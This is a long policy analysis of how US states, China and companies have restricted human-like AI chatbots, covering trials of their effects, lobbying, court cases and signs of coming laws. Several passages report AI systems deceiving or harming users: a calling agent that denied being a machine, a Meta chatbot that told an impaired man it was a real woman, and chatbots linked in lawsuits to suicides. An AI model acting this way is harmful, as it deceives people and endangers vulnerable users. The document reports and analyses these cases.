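In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) asks why people have worried in such similar ways about novels, radios and smartphones. A new technology spreads, adults worry about what it does to the young, and politicians turn to researchers for an answer. The researchers have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they can't build on earlier work. Their slow progress delays policy, and in the meantime another technology arrives.

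This account predicts that research on social media would not quickly settle the questions about chatbots, and that politicians would wait for new research before acting. Researchers are repeating much of the work, as predicted, but legislators did not wait. Virginia's advisory commission, for example, didn't want to repeat the delay over social media, and legislators seem to have learned from the last cycle faster than researchers could.

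### How the explanations match the precedents

The table compares each explanation with the five main precedents.

| Explanation | Duplex | Fake Biden call | Cloned voices | US companions | Chinese companions | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downs: attention fades, institutions stay | Partly | Fits | Poor fit | Too early | Outside its scope | Forecasts a decline but not its date |
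| Kingdon: problem, proposal and politics meet | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits | Fits loosely | Mostly describes afterwards |
| Baumgartner and Jones: calm, then a burst | Fits | Poor fit | Partly | Fits | Partly | Forecasts clusters but not their start |
| Birkland: a harmful shock | Fits | Fits | Poor fit | Fits | Poor fit | Forecasts, if someone lists the events first |
| Orben: panic, then slow research | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit | Partly | Partly | Forecasts the worry but not the timing of laws |
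| Diffusion: governments copy one another | Nothing to copy | Nothing to copy | Partly | Fits | Partly | Forecasts later adopters but not the first |

Duplex supports Birkland because it was vivid but harmed nobody, and no restriction followed. It supports Kingdon because the only available bill, California's, covered online bots and not phone calls. Google's promise to disclose worked much like the thermostat that Baumgartner and Jones describe, since it removed the pressure for further action. The case only partly supports Downs, because people lost interest after an easy fix, without learning that a solution was expensive.

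The FCC made its robocall ruling quickly, but it was an established agency applying a 1991 statute to AI-generated voices, not the kind of upheaval Baumgartner and Jones describe. The aftermath fits Downs's account better, since the ruling survived while the proposed disclosure rule stalled.

Cloned voices are the hardest case for theories that public alarm leads to restriction. The dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice drew enormous attention but led to no law, while Tennessee passed one after an organised campaign. The same lobby has kept up support for the federal bill through four versions, long after a public with nothing at stake would have lost interest. Illinois, California and New York passed laws after Tennessee, but these differ too much in content to be simple copies.

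China's rules don't fit Birkland's theory well because no known death or scandal at home prompted them, although foreign cases may have contributed. The change was large, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but the internet regulator made it without the issue moving to a new venue.

Kingdon's account fits the cases in the table best, partly because it is so hard to contradict. Birkland's fits less well but is more useful, since its failures show where a shock isn't enough or isn't needed. The comparison is also biased toward every theory that starts with alarm, because people remember these precedents for the reaction they caused. Less prominent cases, such as Bland AI's calling agent that denied being a machine, led to criticism but no known official action.

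### What trials of chatbot use have found

Whether the current restrictions are a panic depends partly on how chatbots affect people. In one of the larger early trials, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation, which made nine groups.

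The differences between the groups were tiny. After adjustment for time spent, loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 was 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.03 points lower with the expressive voice. Emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the expressive one. Personal conversations came with slightly more loneliness and slightly less dependence than open-ended ones.

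In the trial, people who chatted with a chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of human-like design. The researchers altered the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", with more or less humour, simulated emotion and invented experience. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, for comparison.

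The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder at parting, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their desire for future AI companionship by almost as much. People initially rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation as the novelty wore off. The design had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04).

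Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one additional person for every 11. These results come from questionnaire answers, not diagnoses, but they suggest that a design can affect a minority of people even when average well-being doesn't change.

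Two findings matter for the laws. Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models and fell at the extreme, so the most human-like design did not produce the most attachment. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations mostly had no effect, which gives little support to New York's and the EU's limits on memory, although four weeks may be too short for memory to matter.

In the best trial of 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked AI assistants in the browsers of 625 American ChatGPT users, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, about enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the break, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People also saw others in person more often, but the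 researchers found no effect on mood or wider well-being.

About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, and participants knew which group they were in, so these results need some caution. More than 80% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break. A plain, impersonal tool that answered the same questions might have had the same effect, so the trial is better evidence about relying on AI than about human-like design.

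Companion apps have less trial evidence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of Replika with three weeks of word games among 183 people and found no overall effect on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports more favourable results, including temporary relief from loneliness and, in a six-week study, improvements in students' well-being from a wellness companion. But it also describes an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

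In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 1,182 users who began the study, 439 answered the second survey. Users chose how much to use the app, so the link may exist because people whose lives were getting worse turned to it more.

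### Panic or response to harm

These trials give some support to people who say panic drove the laws. Over a few weeks, average effects on well-being are small or absent, and some are favourable. New York and California passed their laws without evidence that human-like design harms most users. Previous generations were just as sure that radio was harmful.

Orben's warning about slow research applies here too, because a legislator who waits for a settled answer about one chatbot will probably get it after most people have moved to another. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and published in March 2025, and OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT eleven months later. Zhao and colleagues finished collecting data in July 2026 and reported their results in November, after all twelve states had legislated.

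The main reply is that averages can't reveal rare, severe harm. Suppose a chatbot caused one extra suicide a year for every 100,000 users. A four-week trial with 2,000 participants would have about a 1-in-650 chance of including a single case. Yet among 100 million users, the chatbot would cause 1,000 deaths a year. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about their own sample, which came from the general population and may provide little evidence about vulnerable people.

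This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the harm exists. Roughly 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a very popular chatbot will have thousands of suicides among its users even if it causes none or prevents some. Someone reading a chat log can find an appalling response but can't tell from it whether deaths have become more common. Finding out would require comparing very large groups of similar users who had different designs, and only the companies have those records. The annual reports that California will require from July 2027 may provide some counts, but without a comparison group.

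"Panic" is therefore too strong a word for the laws as a whole, and their provisions should be judged separately. Referring suicidal users to help is sensible and imposes little burden, even if chatbots rarely cause the crisis. Experiments support limiting simulated affection to reduce attachment, but not yet to improve health. There is almost no experimental support for repeatedly reminding users that the bot is a machine.

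*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that a month of routine conversation with a general assistant made people more inclined to seek emotional support from AI, and argues that current rules focus on the wrong users and too short a period. If so, legislators have overreacted to some features of companion apps and paid too little attention to everyday use.

### What drives restriction

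Five precedents are too few to separate the causes statistically, but they are evidence against some explanations. Technical capability explains little about timing. Duplex drew heavy criticism in 2018, when human operators were still making some of its calls, while Google's later calling features drew almost no attention. Better technology made convincing companions and voice clones possible, but it doesn't help forecasters predict which product will face a backlash, or when.

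The number of users also predicts restriction poorly. Italy restricted Replika when the app had about 250,000 paying subscribers worldwide, while assistants with hundreds of millions of users kept adding voices and memory. Scale probably matters indirectly, because if severe harm is rare, a product needs many users before a case reaches the courts or the newspapers.

Concern for minors is a major reason for restrictions on companion products. It figures in Italy's order, China's ban on virtual partners for under-18s and nearly all the American companion laws, and it accounts for most of their strictest provisions. It played little part in the rules on robocalls and cloned voices, so it can't explain restriction in general.

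A named victim seems to help mainly when a legislature has to pass something new. Regulators in Italy and China acted without one.

A law that officials can already use is the best sign that restrictions will come quickly. The FCC had the 1991 statute, and state attorneys general had consumer-protection law. A bill or proposed rule is a much weaker sign because someone still has to adopt it. The NO FAKES Act has had a complete draft for three years, and the FCC proposed its disclosure rule in August 2024, but neither is in force.

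## What narrows, delays or reverses restrictions

Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 in October 2025 after it had passed both houses of the legislature. The veto delayed strict rules on companion chatbots in California by about a year, and New York borrowed from the bill in the meantime. Most forces working against restriction have had similarly partial effects.

### AB 1064 and its successor

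AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. The state Senate had narrowed the bill by removing several provisions that opponents disliked, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). FIPA's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* cites an advocacy group's estimate that tech companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in six months, though that figure seems to cover several AI bills.

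Newsom said he supported the bill's aim but feared it would amount to a total ban for minors, and he promised to work on another bill the following year. His concern was reasonable, since Connecticut's similar test could have that effect if courts read it literally.

A week after California's governor vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media, which had supported the bill, filed a ballot measure that reused much of its wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. A governor can't veto laws that Californians pass by popular vote. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law (CalMatters, 2026). In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into a joint version that included age checks and limits on emotional dependency and simulated romance (Common Sense Media, 2026). The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed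 AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

Other children's advocates objected to a company writing its own rules. Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision in February to drop the measure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which became Adam's Law.

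OpenAI helped shape that bill too. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that Altman tried to reach the governor that week, but it is unclear whether he influenced the amendments.

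The table compares the June draft, as the committee described it, with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Subject | June 2026 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | All go to the attorney general | The attorney general may request one for cause |
| Alerts to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm | For an imminent threat of self-harm, unless the company offers a direct link to a crisis line |
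| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
| The bot's claims about itself | May not claim to be sentient, conscious or human | May not claim to be capable of emotion either |
| Romance and reliance | No specific ban | May not simulate romantic interest or encourage reliance for emotional support |
| Default time limits | One hour per session, two per day | Unchanged |

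The final law has weaker oversight than the draft but stricter rules on human-likeness. Several groups had asked for a ban on simulated intimacy, and the committee's staff suggested moving closer to New York's bill, which built on AB 1064. A forecaster who had heard only that companies were negotiating amendments would probably have expected weaker rules on human-likeness.

Lobbying also delayed an audit requirement only briefly. TechNet, a trade group, told the committee that legislators had removed the requirement from SB 243 in 2025 after the industry objected. Adam's Law restored it a year later, although Eichen and Leong note that most of the new duties don't start until July 2027.

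Companies have also sought exemptions in other states. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they are trying to shape safety rules to exclude some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in six states. Some left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, and five exempted web applications, so they might not have covered popular chatbots from Meta or Google. Such an exemption lets a legislature announce a new law that leaves much of the market unchanged, so a forecast has to specify which products a law must cover to count.

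Eichen and Leong explain that under Adam's Law, companies that exclude minors must still check ages and publicly describe how they do it. Forlini's report that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18 is therefore only partly right.

### Pre-emption and the executive order

Pre-emption is when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but a president can't do so by executive order alone.

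In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reports that the following month OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws but spare child-safety protections. That exemption covered only the draft law, and the order didn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

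The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but it isn't known to have challenged a companion-chatbot law. Congress hasn't passed a general override of state laws, and the House's KIDS Act would let states keep stricter rules. Ten states passed their first companion-chatbot laws after Trump signed the order.

The order may still have led states to focus on minors, as Virginia's advisory commission thought. But some legislators might have avoided restricting adults even without it, because such restrictions are less popular and harder to defend in court.

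OpenAI changed its approach as these efforts faltered. According to Forlini, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, spoke favourably of a federal moratorium in 2025, but a year later the company was backing Adam's Law as a possible national standard. If several large companies come to prefer one strict state law to many different ones, pre-emption will attract less funding, or at least pre-emption without a federal replacement will.

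### Free speech

Courts could do more to stop these laws than lobbyists have, because a judge can block a law after it passes. The main constitutional question is whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers what a chatbot produces.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. She left open whether chatbot output has free-speech protection, although people often describe her ruling as deciding that it has none. The case settled before an appeals court could answer the question, and her ruling doesn't bind other judges.

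The California committee's staff argue that such laws are constitutional. They reason that a traditional program delivers a message a person wrote in advance, whereas a language model generates text that nobody chose. They cite a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that AI can weaken the connection between a system's output and a person's protected expression. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an AI has no more speech rights of its own than a toaster does. The staff are not neutral, because the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1064 and co-wrote Adam's Law.

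Sunstein also accepts that restricting an AI's speech can violate the rights of people, including those who want to hear it. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors add that when a small group carefully shapes a model to express its own views, the output may well be that group's speech. A company that writes a detailed personality for a character has done something close to what a novelist does, so the most deliberately human-like products may have the best claim to protection from laws restricting human-like design.

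Vague wording is another weakness. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the draft's ban on excessive sycophancy was impossible to comply with reliably and might violate the First Amendment. Legislators replaced the ban with the somewhat clearer rule on praise. New York's ban on giving minors "personal opinions" is probably more open to constitutional challenge, because it singles out a kind of speech that the Constitution usually protects strongly.

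Age checks raise a different problem because they burden adults who want lawful material. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages, reasoning that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. That December a federal judge blocked another Texas law, which required app stores to check everyone's age. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed the ruling.

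Chatbot laws fall between these two cases. Supporters can argue that they regulate a hazardous product feature and still let adults use it once they have shown their age. Opponents can answer that people use general assistants to read, write and learn, so an age check on ChatGPT is more like the one at the bookshop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly argued that a California social media law for under-16s would cut young people off from essential information. Lecher reports that Newsom signed it anyway.

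As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a state companion-chatbot law violates the First Amendment. That is weak evidence that the laws would survive a challenge, because most of them don't take effect until 2027.

### Voluntary limits by companies

Companies often restrict a product themselves while legislators are still debating. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI added parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The committee lists similar steps by other companies, including parental controls on Meta's chatbots and a children's mode for xAI's Grok.

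OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit romantic engagement, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims to be human or sentient (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). Adam's Law contains close equivalents of all three. This may explain why its provisions on human-likeness could become stricter while OpenAI supported the bill, since the company had already accepted many similar limits.

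The law built on OpenAI's own work, as O'Leary says, but political and legal pressure also influenced that work. AB 1064 and the Raine lawsuit came before OpenAI's rules for teenagers. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general also asked AI companies for independent audits and safety tests before release, both of which the law now requires. The companies contributed to the law mainly by showing that certain limits were feasible.

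They also influenced the exceptions. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that memory was "integral" to a safe product for teenagers because it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. Adam's Law turns off memory of a child's conversations by default, but its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety or for educational settings. It also lets users aged 16 and over return to stored conversations if the company doesn't use them to build lasting profiles.

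Voluntary limits have sometimes been enough to resolve a complaint, as with Google's promise about Duplex. But after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, more state lawsuits and laws still followed. Google could address the whole complaint with one announcement, whereas removing a feature from Character.AI did nothing about past deaths or other companies' products.

Limits for minors can also make it easier to relax the rules for adults. The day after Newsom's veto, Altman said better age checks would let ChatGPT offer erotica to verified adults. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office accused the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety. So a company's new teen mode is poor evidence that its adult product will become less human-like.

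### Suleyman and Anthropic

AI companies disagree about whether a model should seem to have an inner life. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. He expected people to believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights, so he wanted developers to leave out claims of feeling and other signs of personhood. His proposed limit on human-like design is voluntary and would apply to adults as well as children.

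Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, which applies only in extreme cases and exempts research and dark fiction. TechSpot (2026) reports that Suleyman called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" and argued that models trained to think their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Anthropic's policy restricts users and doesn't require its models to claim feelings, so the two positions conflict more directly over what to tell models about themselves than over product design.

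Suleyman's view gives legislators a reason to restrict chatbots' claims to have feelings, whatever the user's age. Anthropic's view could support an objection to any law that forces a model to deny having feelings, because a confident denial might be false. Adam's Law avoids this problem because it forbids a chatbot to tell children it is sentient but doesn't require it to say it isn't. Neither view appears to have changed a law so far.

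### The case for companions

Defenders of companion chatbots say that restrictions take something valuable from lonely people. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These were users' own reports, and nobody knows what would have happened without the app. But legislators who consider deaths that families attribute to chatbots should also consider these reports.

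Critics reply that short-term comfort can weaken other relationships. A companion that is always available and never needs anything in return may give people, especially the young, unrealistic expectations of friends. The trials described earlier don't settle the question.

The argument from autonomy is that adults may choose many relationships and habits that others think unwise, whether or not these benefit people on average. Most companion users also know that they are talking to software. The usual reply is that people consent before they become attached, when they can't easily judge how hard it will be to stop. That reply supports limits on sudden price rises or manipulative messages when users say goodbye better than it supports a ban on affectionate characters.

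The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, has warned that states risk over-regulating AI companions. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, shares part of this worry, and its *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that some proposals to make developers liable would create new problems. Critics of the industry answer that voluntary safeguards came late and often failed. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, accepted that chatbots can have benefits overall but argued that companies had released them without adequate safeguards, and that the chatbots' design conveys a misleading "humanness" despite reminders that they are not human.

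So far the autonomy argument has mostly prevailed for American adults. When Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked California to extend Adam's Law to all users, legislators kept it focused on children. The argument has had less influence in China, where regulators narrowed their draft but kept the ban on making adults dependent.

### What has stopped a restriction

Inaction has stopped restrictions more reliably than open opposition. The FCC's proposal to make callers disclose AI voices was never voted down, but it has not advanced since 2024. After AB 1064 was publicly defeated, its sponsor proposed a ballot measure within a week. A blocked bill with an organised sponsor and another route to enactment is more likely to return than a proposal that an agency has stopped working on. Opposition is probably stronger than the visible cases suggest, because many bills die in committee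 unnoticed.

Reversals are rarer still. No state is known to have repealed a companion-chatbot law outright. California repealed SB 243's provisions for minors but replaced them with stricter ones in Adam's Law. Club for Growth's petition to loosen the rules on political robocalls has not succeeded.

Free-speech law is the main uncertainty because, although it has mostly affected how legislators word their bills, courts could still use it to strike down whole provisions. New York's second law is the most likely early test because it combines broad limits on what a chatbot may say with age checks for adults.

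## Warning signs of a coming backlash

A leading indicator is a measurable sign that tends to change before the outcome does. The best leading indicators of a law on human-like AI are official steps, such as a regulator announcing that an old statute covers a new product. News coverage, polls and leaked documents are better at predicting a public outcry, which often fades without leading to a law. A market backlash would have its own signs, but nobody has been able to test them because no major product has clearly faced one.

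### Bills

The Future of Privacy Forum was tracking about 70 chatbot bills in American legislatures in early February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, 2026). By March it counted 98 in 34 states, about half of them on companion chatbots (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Its latest total is about 126 bills in 37 states (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

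A running total of bills can only rise, and this one rose fastest early in the year, when most state legislatures sit. It is also a poor guide to whether any one bill will pass. Twelve states enacted a companion-chatbot law in 2026, counting California and New York, which each enacted their second. Those twelve are about a third of the states with a chatbot bill, but their laws represent only about a tenth of the bills, partly because legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers.

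Failed bills can return. Virginia's legislature sent two unsuccessful companion bills to its advisory commission for study. The commission's chief analyst told Hendrix (2026), in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, that this usually means the sponsors may try again.

A bill's progress through a legislature is a better warning sign than its introduction. According to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), at least six more states had moved a chatbot bill past committee or through a full chamber by about the end of February. By September, ten states had passed their first companion laws. But the governors of California and Arizona vetoed bills that had passed both chambers. Michigan's SB 760, which would restrict human-like or emotional systems, has passed one chamber and will lapse unless it becomes law before the session ends this month.

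Democrats introduced 53% of the bills in the March count and Republicans 46%, so neither party as a whole seems likely to block such laws. But bipartisan support doesn't predict which bills will pass. The NO FAKES Act has had support from both parties for three years without passing.

Some critics think the number of bills mainly reflects alarm. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that every new technology triggers a legislative reflex to protect children. If so, the laws may be unwise, but the number of bills predicts regulation just as well, because alarmed legislators also pass laws.

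### Attorneys general

State attorneys general announce their joint letters and lawsuits in press releases, so both are easy to count. In November 2026, 45 of them urged Congress to pass the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online* (Jeter, 2026). The same month, 42 challenged the sale of Character.AI's user data.

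Official action has followed joint letters from attorneys general by anywhere from weeks to more than a year. The FCC ruled on AI voices about three weeks after 26 attorneys general asked it to. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI five months later, and eight states sued OpenAI nine months after that. Joanna Forster, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government in February 2026, expected "a kind of crescendo effect" after Kentucky's suit, which is roughly what happened.

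Signing a letter takes little effort, however, and only about a quarter of the dozens of states that signed one in 2025 have since sued Character.AI or OpenAI. Many of the letters also aren't about human-likeness. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists one to xAI about sexual images made without consent. Such images would be just as objectionable if they came from an image generator with no personality.

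A government lawsuit is itself regulatory backlash, so it is a warning sign only of later backlash, such as a settlement that changes the product, which can take years. Forty-two attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta over children's safety, and the settlement came in August 2026. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to age verification and daily limits for teenagers and to pay up to $17.1 billion.

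### Lawsuits over deaths

The Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 lawsuits over chatbots in March 2026, mostly brought by parents of children who had killed or tried to kill themselves. By September there were at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). NPR's count covers more kinds of harm, so the real increase was probably smaller than the difference between the two counts.

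New York passed its first AI companion law seven months after Megan Garcia sued. Colorado moved at a similar pace. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023 after using Character.AI. Her family sued in September 2025, her mother approached state legislators, and the state enacted its law in 2026.

Forecasters need to check what chatbot lawsuits allege as well as count them. Baker Botts found that chatbot wiretap suits rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025, but those suits concern the recording of conversations, not human-like design. In suits over a death, the person's age also matters, because the strictest parts of most American companion laws, such as limits on romance and emotional manipulation, apply only to minors. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who had developed a relationship with Gemini, sued Google over his suicide. Google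 said Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. More suits over adults' deaths would be a better sign of stricter rules for adults than another suit over a teenager's.

Rulings on motions to dismiss have been less useful for predicting legislation. The ruling in Garcia's case came in the same month as New York's law and four months after legislators introduced California's bill, so neither state waited for it. These rulings matter more to other plaintiffs, including states, because they show which claims a judge will hear. They are also rare, since companies often settle.

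### Incident databases and news coverage

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, is the best-known source of incident counts. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. That total covers all kinds of AI, so a forecaster must pick out the cases involving human-like design.

Databases that rely on press reports cannot give earlier warning than the press. The press did not report Sewell Setzer's death for eight months, or Peralta's for nearly two years. These databases are more useful for compiling past cases than for spotting new ones early.

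News archives such as GDELT and Media Cloud let anyone count articles over time, but the totals depend heavily on the search terms. A search for "chatbot" and "election" in autumn 2026, for instance, would find stories about campaigns that used AI to text voters, the subject of CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Coverage is also a poor guide to legislation. Google Duplex was widely covered for a week and no restriction followed, whereas reports of cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls appeared ten months before the FCC's ruling.

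### Opinion polls

Americans strongly support protecting children from romantic chatbots. In February 2025, three months before New York's first law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation polled more than 2,000 registered voters. MacKenzie reports in *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* that 82% would bar under-16s from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships. A smaller majority, 61%, thought it unacceptable for companies to offer such chatbots at all.

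Some poll questions are hard to disagree with. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* describes a YouGov poll of 2,000 adults, 90% of whom agreed that families should be able to sue if an AI product contributed to harms such as suicide or sexual exploitation in their child. When asked to choose between protecting children from such harms and stopping state laws that "could burden tech companies", 90% again chose protecting children. Neither result shows how people feel about a chatbot that is merely affectionate.

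Opinion on companionship itself is more divided. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for loneliness. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 39% said they do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help. The remaining 42% gave neither answer.

Wording also affects estimates of how many people use AI this way. The Next Web (2026) reports that in a February 2026 Pew survey, 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support. Three months later, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put social, emotional and personal use at 27%. Its list of purposes included amusement and advice on personal matters, so someone who asked ChatGPT how to apologise to a sister could count as a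 companion user.

General unease about AI is a poor predictor of lost customers. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found in a May 2026 survey that 69% of American adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. Yet 65% had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. General unease is also weak evidence about human-like design in particular. In October, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), but concern about jobs or data centres could explain that answer.

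These polls asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. Support for protecting children is also so high that it has little room to rise before a law passes. A change in answers to one repeated question, preferably about adults, would be a better warning sign.

### Leaked documents

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could write. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and listed "your youthful form is a work of art" as an acceptable thing to tell a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old had died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had insisted it was a real woman.

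Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the leak, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies within two weeks. California's governor signed SB 243 two months after the leak, but legislators had introduced the bill seven months before the leak, so the leak probably only helped it pass.

Leaks are unpredictable, and a year without one doesn't mean that companies have no embarrassing documents. The most damaging passages in Meta's rules were also about sex with minors, not human-likeness in general. Court records are a steadier source because companies in a lawsuit have to give internal documents to the other side, and some of these become public.

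### Sudden safety changes

Companies use blog posts, help pages and release notes to announce new limits, which sometimes precede new laws. By February 2026, both Meta and Character.AI had cut off minors' access to chatbots, and ten more states passed companion chatbot laws in the following months. But no law followed Google's promise to have Duplex identify itself.

A company's change seems more likely to end a dispute when it fixes the whole complaint and the company has little reason to reverse it. Character.AI's limits didn't satisfy the states, which object in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the limits are voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could undo them.

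A stronger sign that a law is coming is when a company accepts a limit and then wants its competitors to follow it. Levy reports that after its settlement, Meta quickly urged other companies to adopt similar measures. OpenAI similarly supported Adam's Law, which resembled its own rules for teenagers. Such a law adds little burden for the company and may be harder on its rivals.

### The November 2026 elections

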